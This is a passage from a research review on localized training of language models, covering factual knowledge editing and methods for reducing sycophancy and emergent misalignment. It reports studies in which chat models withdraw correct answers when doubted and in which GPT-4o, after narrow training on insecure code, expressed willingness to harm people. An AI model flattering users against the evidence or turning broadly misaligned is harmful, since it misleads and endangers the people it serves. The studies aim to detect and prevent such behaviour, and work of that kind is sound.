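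| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

With ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 57% of replies got the top mark and 24% got zero, so the model usually used the new fact either fully or not at all. In 81% of the correct replies, it stated the intermediate fact first, then reasoned from it. This suggests that a model can use an edit it would otherwise miss if it first writes the edited fact down. Singh saw a similar effect with an editor that stores facts outside the weights, where answering MQuAKE questions one step at a time raised accuracy from 22.5% to 47.5%.

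These results weaken the claim that edits can't support reasoning, but the overfitting remains. The overfitting rates were measured on sentence completion, so they may overstate how often a chat user would see the wrong answer. Even so, the edited model failed completely on a quarter of the questions, although the edit worked every time on the prompt used to make it.

### Giving fine-tuning a fair test

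If ROME and MEMIT break down under many edits, fine-tuning is worth reconsidering as a simpler alternative. Its poor record in editing studies depends heavily on how researchers ran it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, examined the existing code and found that it trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it makes several passes through the whole dataset, called epochs, and adjusts the model slightly for each fact on every pass.

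Depth-first training lets later facts overwrite earlier ones. When LLaMA3-8B was trained this way on 1,000 zsRE facts, split into five groups and taught in order, the first group ended with a success rate of 51% and the last with 96%. After five epochs of breadth-first training, every group was between 97% and 99%.

The next table compares the two orders for FT-M on the same 1,000 facts, still with one fact per training step. Each cell gives the depth-first score, then the breadth-first score. General ability is an average over standard benchmarks.

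| Model | Edit success (%) | Paraphrases (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 |

Changing the order repaired the edits, but the models' general ability remained far below its pre-editing levels of 57.3%, 44.8% and 58.5%. Much of the remaining damage came from updating the weights after every fact, which makes each step erratic. Averaging the gradient over a mini-batch of facts, as ordinary fine-tuning does, preserved far more general ability but slightly reduced performance on paraphrases.

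The repair did not help every baseline. FT-L, a capped version of fine-tuning that many studies use, still scored near zero because its code trains only on the last token of each answer. The criticism applies only to tests with many edits. ROME's original comparison gave each model a single new fact, so the order of training could not have affected the results.

### Searching for the best place to train

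FT-M still trained the weights that earlier editing research had singled out. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested that choice by fine-tuning each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers in five ways. They trained the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP block, only the MLP's up-projection matrix, or only its down-projection matrix, which ROME and MEMIT edit. They did 160 separate runs with 1,000 facts each, and repeated the search in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

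The models learned the edits almost perfectly at nearly every location, which fits the finding of Hase and colleagues that edits can succeed in many layers. Edits generalized best to paraphrases in the early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The models best preserved their general ability when training changed only one MLP matrix, especially in the later layers. The researchers prioritized general ability and chose the down-projection matrix in layer 22 of LLaMA3-8B, the down-projection matrix in layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 in Mistral-7B.

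The researchers chose these locations from measured results, without causal tracing. In LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit layers 4 to 8, far from layer 22. The search is good evidence that location matters and that a developer can find a good one by trying them all. The researchers also tried training several layers and the whole model, but dropped both because the edits worked poorly and general ability suffered. This suggests that restricting an update helps, but the main comparison doesn't include figures for these runs, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

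The combined method, LocFT-BF (localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline), trains one location on mini-batches over several epochs. The table compares it with MEMIT and AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits. Each cell gives edit success, success on paraphrases and general ability, as percentages. The models generated their own answers, without teacher forcing.

| Test and model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | LocFT-BF |
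|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, LLaMA3-8B | 26.2, 23.3, 25.7 | 64.5, 40.6, 54.7 | 99.0, 75.8, 57.0 |
| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 24.3, 19.6, 18.1 | 3.3, 3.0, 15.1 | 98.9, 49.6, 42.7 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6, 32.1, 47.9 | 2.7, 2.3, 16.3 | 98.9, 74.4, 59.1 |
| CounterFact, LLaMA3-8B | 71.9, 48.5, 19.3 | 94.3, 39.9, 54.1 | 99.7, 33.2, 57.1 |
| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 37.8, 28.2, 15.6 | 6.7, 6.7, 15.5 | 99.7, 39.5, 41.5 |
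| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4, 40.9, 44.0 | 32.2, 18.1, 17.5 | 99.7, 11.8, 58.5 |

LocFT-BF had the highest edit success in every row and kept general ability within about 3.5 points of its original level. Its weakness was CounterFact paraphrases, which put irrelevant text before the question. It scored below MEMIT and AlphaEdit on these, because both methods use random openings during editing, which prepare the edited model for such text. When the researchers trained LocFT-BF on the same kind of text, it scored higher than both.

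The method also scaled to more edits than competing methods. It made 100,000 zsRE edits in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with near-perfect success and little loss of general ability, although success on paraphrases declined. RLEdit and UltraEdit, the two strongest competing methods, lost general ability quickly after 20,000 edits. A full search in Qwen2.5-72B would have taken too much compute, so the researchers reused the location from the 7B model. Matching either the layer number or the relative depth worked. With 100,000 edits, the 72B model reached 99.8% edit success and 57.6% on paraphrases, and its general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

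LocFT-BF has one clear advantage in this comparison because it trains on all the edits together and returns to each one several times, whereas a sequential editor may train on each fact once. To add facts as they arrive, a developer would have to keep the earlier ones and retrain on the whole collection. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit in LLaMA3-8B, retraining on 3,000 zsRE facts takes about 14 minutes, which is practical for daily updates but slow for corrections that must take effect immediately.

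A more serious gap is that the main comparison doesn't measure damage to neighbouring facts, which general benchmarks can miss. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a simpler fine-tuning method made the model give the new answer for other subjects in 92 to 98% of cases, far more often than ROME or MEMIT did. Breadth-first training on thousands of edits with different answers may prevent this, because no single answer would fit every edit. But LocFT-BF needs the same test before anyone can call it more precise than the editors it beat.

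### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

Edited facts can be lost when a model is later fine-tuned on unrelated material. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining. The model was fine-tuned on web text, factual sentences, film reviews or instructions, after any text related to the facts was removed. About 80% of the pretraining facts survived each kind of training, while the edited facts generally survived at lower rates.

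One edit made the model answer that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5. Before the edit, the model gave the answer "Microsoft" a probability of only 25.8%. ROME raised the probability of "Apple" to 99.2%, but after 1.2 passes through unrelated web text it had fallen to 4.9%, and the model gave "Intel" a higher probability than either "Apple" or "Microsoft". A high probability right after an edit is therefore a poor predictor of how long the edit will last.

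Other researchers have recovered the old answers from ROME-edited models by masking part of the edited matrix. Such cases therefore don't show that ROME erases old knowledge, although Wen and Zhang take them as a sign that it does.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a much larger study, with 254 combinations of models, editors and training methods. Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but by very different amounts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, LoRA training on commonsense questions reduced edit success in Llama2-7B from 93.2% to 50.5%. Full fine-tuning of GPT-J barely changed MEMIT's success, from 99.1% to 98.7%. AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit's projection puts edits in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, which later training can change freely.

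The two studies seem to disagree about whether freezing the edited layers protects edits. Wen and Zhang found that it helped. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, edited facts lasted as well as facts from pretraining when they trained only the layers above layer 40. Retention was lowest when they trained five layers around the edit. Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit in Llama2. With 100 CounterFact edits, success was 98% after training all the layers but 72% after training only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed.

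The 98% is doubtful, however, because the paper's main results give that figure for GPT-2 XL. For Llama2, with the same editor and number of edits, the figures are 48% to 66% after training all the layers. The result for 1,000 edits has the same problem. If the lower figures are the right comparison, freezing the edited layers helped in Llama2 too, though it didn't fully protect the edits. Given ROME's formula, incomplete protection is to be expected. An edit takes effect only when the subject produces roughly the key that the editor recorded, and training the layers below can change that key even if the edited matrix stays frozen.

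## Changing behaviours: sycophancy and emergent misalignment

A disposition such as deferring to the user can show up in almost any conversation, so unlike a fact, it has no single subject whose key vector an editor can target. Researchers have tried localized updates on two dispositions in particular. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence, for example by withdrawing a correct answer when the user doubts it. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In the best-known case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then expressed willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in the same model.

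Sycophancy and emergent misalignment call for different uses of localization. A developer who wants to train sycophancy out of a model has to decide which weights to train. With emergent misalignment, the developer wants the model to learn a narrow task and needs to prevent that training from making it misaligned more broadly.

### Pinpoint tuning

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied chat models that back down when challenged. They asked a question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B-Chat apologized almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

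They used path patching to find the attention heads responsible:

1. They ran the model on a challenge ("I don't think that is true, are you sure?") and on a version in which the user agrees ("I do think that is true, are you sure?").
2. In the first run they replaced one head's output with its output from the second, holding all other heads and MLPs at their original values so that only the head's direct effect on the reply counted.
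3. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for beginning its reply with an apology.

If y is the model's score for a reply, then

F = y(apology) / (y(apology) + y(standing firm))

effect of a head = (F after patching − F before) / F before

A head that lowers F from 0.80 to 0.76 has an effect of −5%, about the size of the largest effect in Llama-2-13B. To check the ranking, the researchers replaced each top head's output with its average over the prompts in which the user agrees. As they replaced the outputs of more heads, the share of replies with an apology fell from 100% to 18%.

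Supervised pinpoint tuning then trains only the highest-ranked heads, which were 3 to 4% of the heads in each model. In the training examples, the model keeps a correct first answer when challenged, but apologizes for a wrong one and corrects it. The table compares pinpoint tuning with full fine-tuning on the same data. Each cell gives the percentages before training, after full fine-tuning and after pinpoint tuning, in that order.

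| Model | Did not apologize | Kept correct answers | StrategyQA (reasoning) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4, 59.1, 70.7 | 21.2, 80.0, 80.3 | 37.0, 20.1, 43.8 | 24.7, 14.6, 23.5 | 16.5, 2.4, 17.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.1, 61.6, 71.9 | 18.9, 84.1, 86.7 | 64.2, 60.9, 65.3 | 33.9, 25.3, 35.5 | 23.2, 18.3, 20.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.2, 65.5, 82.5 | 23.7, 86.1, 91.3 | 56.9, 56.0, 63.8 | 49.5, 45.3, 51.2 | 37.8, 8.9, 36.6 |
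| Mistral-7B | 4.7, 52.5, 69.7 | 63.6, 78.5, 84.7 | 65.8, 8.2, 66.7 | 42.6, 32.5, 43.8 | 29.3, 20.1, 36.0 |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning in every model and did far less damage to other skills. But some of the full fine-tuning runs look faulty. Mistral scored 8.2% on StrategyQA after full fine-tuning, which is much worse than guessing because the questions are yes-or-no. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected format.

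A developer could also avoid this damage by using LoRA, without locating specific heads. With rank-16 adapters throughout Llama-2-13B, the model scored 66.0% on StrategyQA and 37.9% on GSM8K, slightly above pinpoint tuning on both. It was nearly as good as the pinpoint-tuned model at not apologizing (70.0%) but kept fewer of its correct answers (79.7%). Applying LoRA only to the selected heads gave 86.3% and 86.2% on the two sycophancy measures.

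Chen and colleagues also trained five versions of Llama-2-13B, each with 64 randomly chosen heads. On average, these models did not apologize in 60.1% of cases and kept 74.1% of their correct answers, compared with 71.9% and 86.7% for the selected heads. The standard deviations across the random draws were 7.4 and 4.7 points. The choice of heads seems to have mattered for the target behaviour, as with LoFiT on TruthfulQA.

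The advantage was smaller in overall accuracy. After the challenge, 47.6% of all answers were right with the selected heads and 45.9% with random ones. Before the challenge, the selected heads scored lower, at 47.0% against 49.5%. Compared with random heads, they therefore made the model more likely to stand by its answers but slightly less accurate initially. The researchers did not report reasoning, mathematics or programming scores for the random heads, so the large difference in side effects was shown only against full fine-tuning, as in most of the trials on ordinary tasks.

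The pinpoint tuning paper cites an experiment with DARE as evidence that a developer must find the right components first. DARE fully fine-tunes a model, deletes most of the resulting weight changes at random and scales up the rest. Deleting 98.7% of the changes left as many as pinpoint tuning makes, yet the model did about as badly on general skills as after full fine-tuning. But DARE multiplies the remaining changes by about 78 to preserve the overall effect of the original training, including its damage. Training only a random set of weights from the start might have done much less harm.

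The training also hardly affected another kind of sycophancy. Before training, Llama-2-13B chose the answer matching the user's stated view 83.5% of the time on survey questions about language research, philosophy and politics. This fell to 80.7% after full fine-tuning and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. Both methods mainly taught the model how to respond to "Are you sure?".

### Later tests on sycophancy

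Two 2026 studies used pinpoint tuning as a baseline, and its effect was narrow in both. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested pinpoint tuning on SmolLM3-3B with true-or-false questions. They asked each question with and without a statement of the user's opinion, and measured how often the opinion changed the answer.

The researchers used path patching to select 32 of the model's 576 heads, then checked the choice by setting those heads' outputs to zero. The sycophantic fraction (F with true and false as the two possible answers) was 0.43 with the selected heads disabled and 0.59 with 32 random heads disabled. This suggests that the selected heads contribute to the behaviour, though the comparison used a single random set. The result does not show that they are the best heads to train, because the researchers did not train random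 heads.

They trained LoRA adapters across all attention heads on the same examples. They tested every model with its usual prompt and with a second prompt that also asked what percentage of people would answer "true".

| Heads trained | Changed answers, usual prompt (%) | Changed answers, second prompt (%) | Accuracy without user's opinion, second prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 26.6 | 91 |
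| 32 selected heads | 3.0 | 19.0 | 76 |
| All heads | 1.0 | 2.0 | 97 |

Pinpoint tuning worked well on the prompt used in training, but most of the benefit disappeared with the second prompt, and the model became less accurate when nobody was pressing it. Mytsyk and colleagues attribute this to training so few heads on one instruction format. That is plausible, since the broader update used the same data and its benefit carried over to the second prompt. But the pinpoint run also had twice the learning rate and trained only two of the four attention matrices. Each method had one run and 100 test questions, so the cause remains uncertain.

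In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) chose MLP weights instead of attention heads. They passed activations from Gemma-2 models through sparse autoencoders and trained a linear probe to tell sycophantic answers from others. They then converted the probe's weights back into the model's coordinates and selected the roughly 3% of neurons with the largest values. By "neurons" they mean entries of the vector that enters the MLP block, not the block's intermediate values. They trained only the weights connected to the selected neurons, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

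The next table shows how often each model chose the answer matching the user's view on the three surveys Chen and colleagues used. Each cell gives the percentages for the 2B and 9B models, and lower is better.

| Part trained | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3, 98.6 | 50.2, 74.2 | 90.4, 98.7 |
| Heads chosen by path patching | 89.8, 98.7 | 50.1, 74.0 | 90.4, 99.3 |
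| Neurons chosen with the autoencoder | 50.0, 83.4 | 79.6, 86.1 | 50.2, 60.8 |
| Neurons chosen from raw activations | 50.3, 79.9 | 86.4, 92.2 | 54.0, 69.6 |

Neuron training greatly reduced agreement with the user on two surveys but made both models more sycophantic on politics. The 2B model's two improved scores are close to 50%, the score expected from choosing at random between two answers, so training may have changed which option the model prefers regardless of the user's view. On another benchmark, both models copied the user's position less but accepted delusional statements slightly more often.

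Pinpoint tuning barely changed any of these survey scores, which is consistent with its weak transfer in the original study. The autoencoder was not clearly necessary, because a probe on raw activations gave similar results. O'Brien and colleagues did not train randomly chosen neurons for comparison or test general skills, so their study can't show that the neurons were well chosen or that training them preserved those skills.

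### Restricting what the model learns

Pinpoint tuning limits which weights training can change but allows any change to those weights that fits the training data. Two methods for emergent misalignment instead let training change weights in many parts of the model but restrict how its activations can change.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training. A researcher first looks for directions in the activations, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The researcher then reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and picks out the directions that seem to represent something undesirable. In a model trained on insecure code, texts about crime, violence or secrets activated some of these directions.

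During fine-tuning, CAFT subtracts the part of the hidden state h that lies along each chosen direction d, a vector of length one:

h ← h − (d · h) d

With h = (3, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3.4. Subtracting 3.4d from h gives the new state (0.96, −0.72), which has no component along d. Later layers never receive that component, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening it, and the model has to learn the task in some other way.

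According to Schreiber and Goldstein, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold. With principal components, the reduction was 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples gave more misalignment than CAFT at the same level of coding vulnerabilities, so CAFT was not just limiting how much the models learned. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random ones or the strongest ones, which is good evidence that the choice mattered.

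CAFT needs no examples of the misbehaviour it is meant to prevent, which is useful if a model behaves well in every available test but might misbehave later. However, someone must be able to recognize the unwanted concept. CAFT failed on one task that required separating two grammatical concepts, because the researchers could not find directions that isolated them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, choose features by a causal test and penalize their growth instead of removing them. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder for layer 20. Their search has three stages:

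1. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it becomes misaligned, then find the features whose average activation rose or fell the most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether this causes misaligned answers, and subtract it in the misaligned copy to see whether this cures them. For features that fell, reverse the signs.
3. Vary the strength of these interventions and keep the 20 features with the strongest effects at an acceptable level of incoherent text.

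They then fine-tune the original model again with an extra loss term. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

penalty = max(0, z_new − z_old)²

where z_new is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z_old its activation in the original. If the activation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09, and if it falls there is no penalty. Features that fall with misalignment have the opposite rule. A factor λ sets how much the sum of these penalties counts relative to the task.

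In the main experiment, the model had to learn to give bad financial advice while behaving normally elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers to 40% of the general test prompts. The penalty lowered this to 21% at moderate strength. At high strength it lowered misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing all layers after layer 20 lowered misalignment from 38% to 3% and kept incoherence near its normal level.

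The features found with financial advice also worked when the researchers trained the model on other domains, such as bad legal advice or vulnerable code. Across six domains, the penalty reduced misalignment by up to 95%. At the setting that gave a 93% reduction, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. At the same level of task performance, the penalty prevented more misalignment than four other methods, including a general penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

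Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested whether the causal search was necessary. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only because their activations had changed most, gave at best a partial reduction. The comparison with the most-changed features is more informative, since most autoencoder features are rarely active and penalizing random ones may do almost nothing. This is some of the clearest evidence for causal selection, although the search selects features to penalize rather than weights to train.

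The protection weakened when training continued for several passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. Misalignment still returned when the later layers were frozen, so it did not depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the retrained model's layer-20 activations with the original model's while it generated answers eliminated the misalignment, so the misaligned signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could also produce misalignment. Penalizing them together with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower, but the penalty can cover only features that have already been found.

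### Stopping earlier or training more gently

A developer may be able to avoid emergent misalignment just by training less. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and they counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were misaligned in both training runs.

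In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the researchers looked for the last saved checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. By then the models had learned an average of 93% of the task, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. The fine-tuning service for GPT-4o gave no access to checkpoints, so the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

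These remedies require no interpretability analysis of the model, so they are an important baseline for CAFT and BLOCK-EM. But early stopping requires a test that can detect the misbehaviour, and using the same test to choose a checkpoint and report success makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Early stopping may also leave a hidden tendency towards misalignment in place. Under prompts designed to provoke misalignment, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, whereas the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 resembled the version trained on secure code.

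Early stopping failed when the training data contained reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and none could retain 90% of the task without misalignment. This is partly because harmful medical advice is close to what the alignment test measures, so the intended behaviour and the side effect are harder to separate. Early stopping was more useful against a different side effect, a loss of truthfulness on general questions. It prevented this loss in four of the six medical runs analysed, with at least 90% of the task retained.

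BLOCK-EM was tested mostly on bad-advice data, so it may help where early stopping does not, but nobody has compared the two on the same models and data. BLOCK-EM has also been tried only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence for CAFT is more direct because it was compared with training on less data. Schreiber and Goldstein accept that CAFT achieves a better balance of task performance and alignment on the two models tested, but they recommend early stopping because it doesn't require a new analysis of each model. A developer could also use both.

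### Whether misaligned models share a place to target

Localization would be more practical if the same components caused misalignment regardless of the training data. BLOCK-EM's features transfer between domains, which suggests some overlap. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

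For each copy, they computed the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then moved one head's output at a time from the copy into the original model and measured how far this shifted the hidden state at layer 23 in the misaligned direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked, three appeared in the top five for all three copies, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18.

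To test whether the selected heads affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy wrote its answers. The control did the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
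| Five selected heads | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Five random heads, average | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The selected heads did better than every random set, and the answers stayed at least as coherent. The effect was weakest in the medical copy, where more than half of the misalignment remained. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one copy to another recovered 59% to 119% of their usual effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

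This is good evidence of a shared route to misaligned behaviour in these models, but it comes from nine test prompts and one base model, with the same random seed for all three training runs. It also doesn't show where training stored the change. A head's output can differ because it receives different input from earlier layers, and training added adapters to both the attention and MLP blocks. Haseeb and Tahir therefore do not claim to have found the weight updates responsible.

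They also did not train a new copy with the shared heads frozen, which would test whether freezing them prevents misalignment. BLOCK-EM gives a reason to expect that freezing them would protect the model only temporarily. Its penalty also targeted a mechanism shared across domains, but with enough further training the model became misaligned through other features in the same layer.
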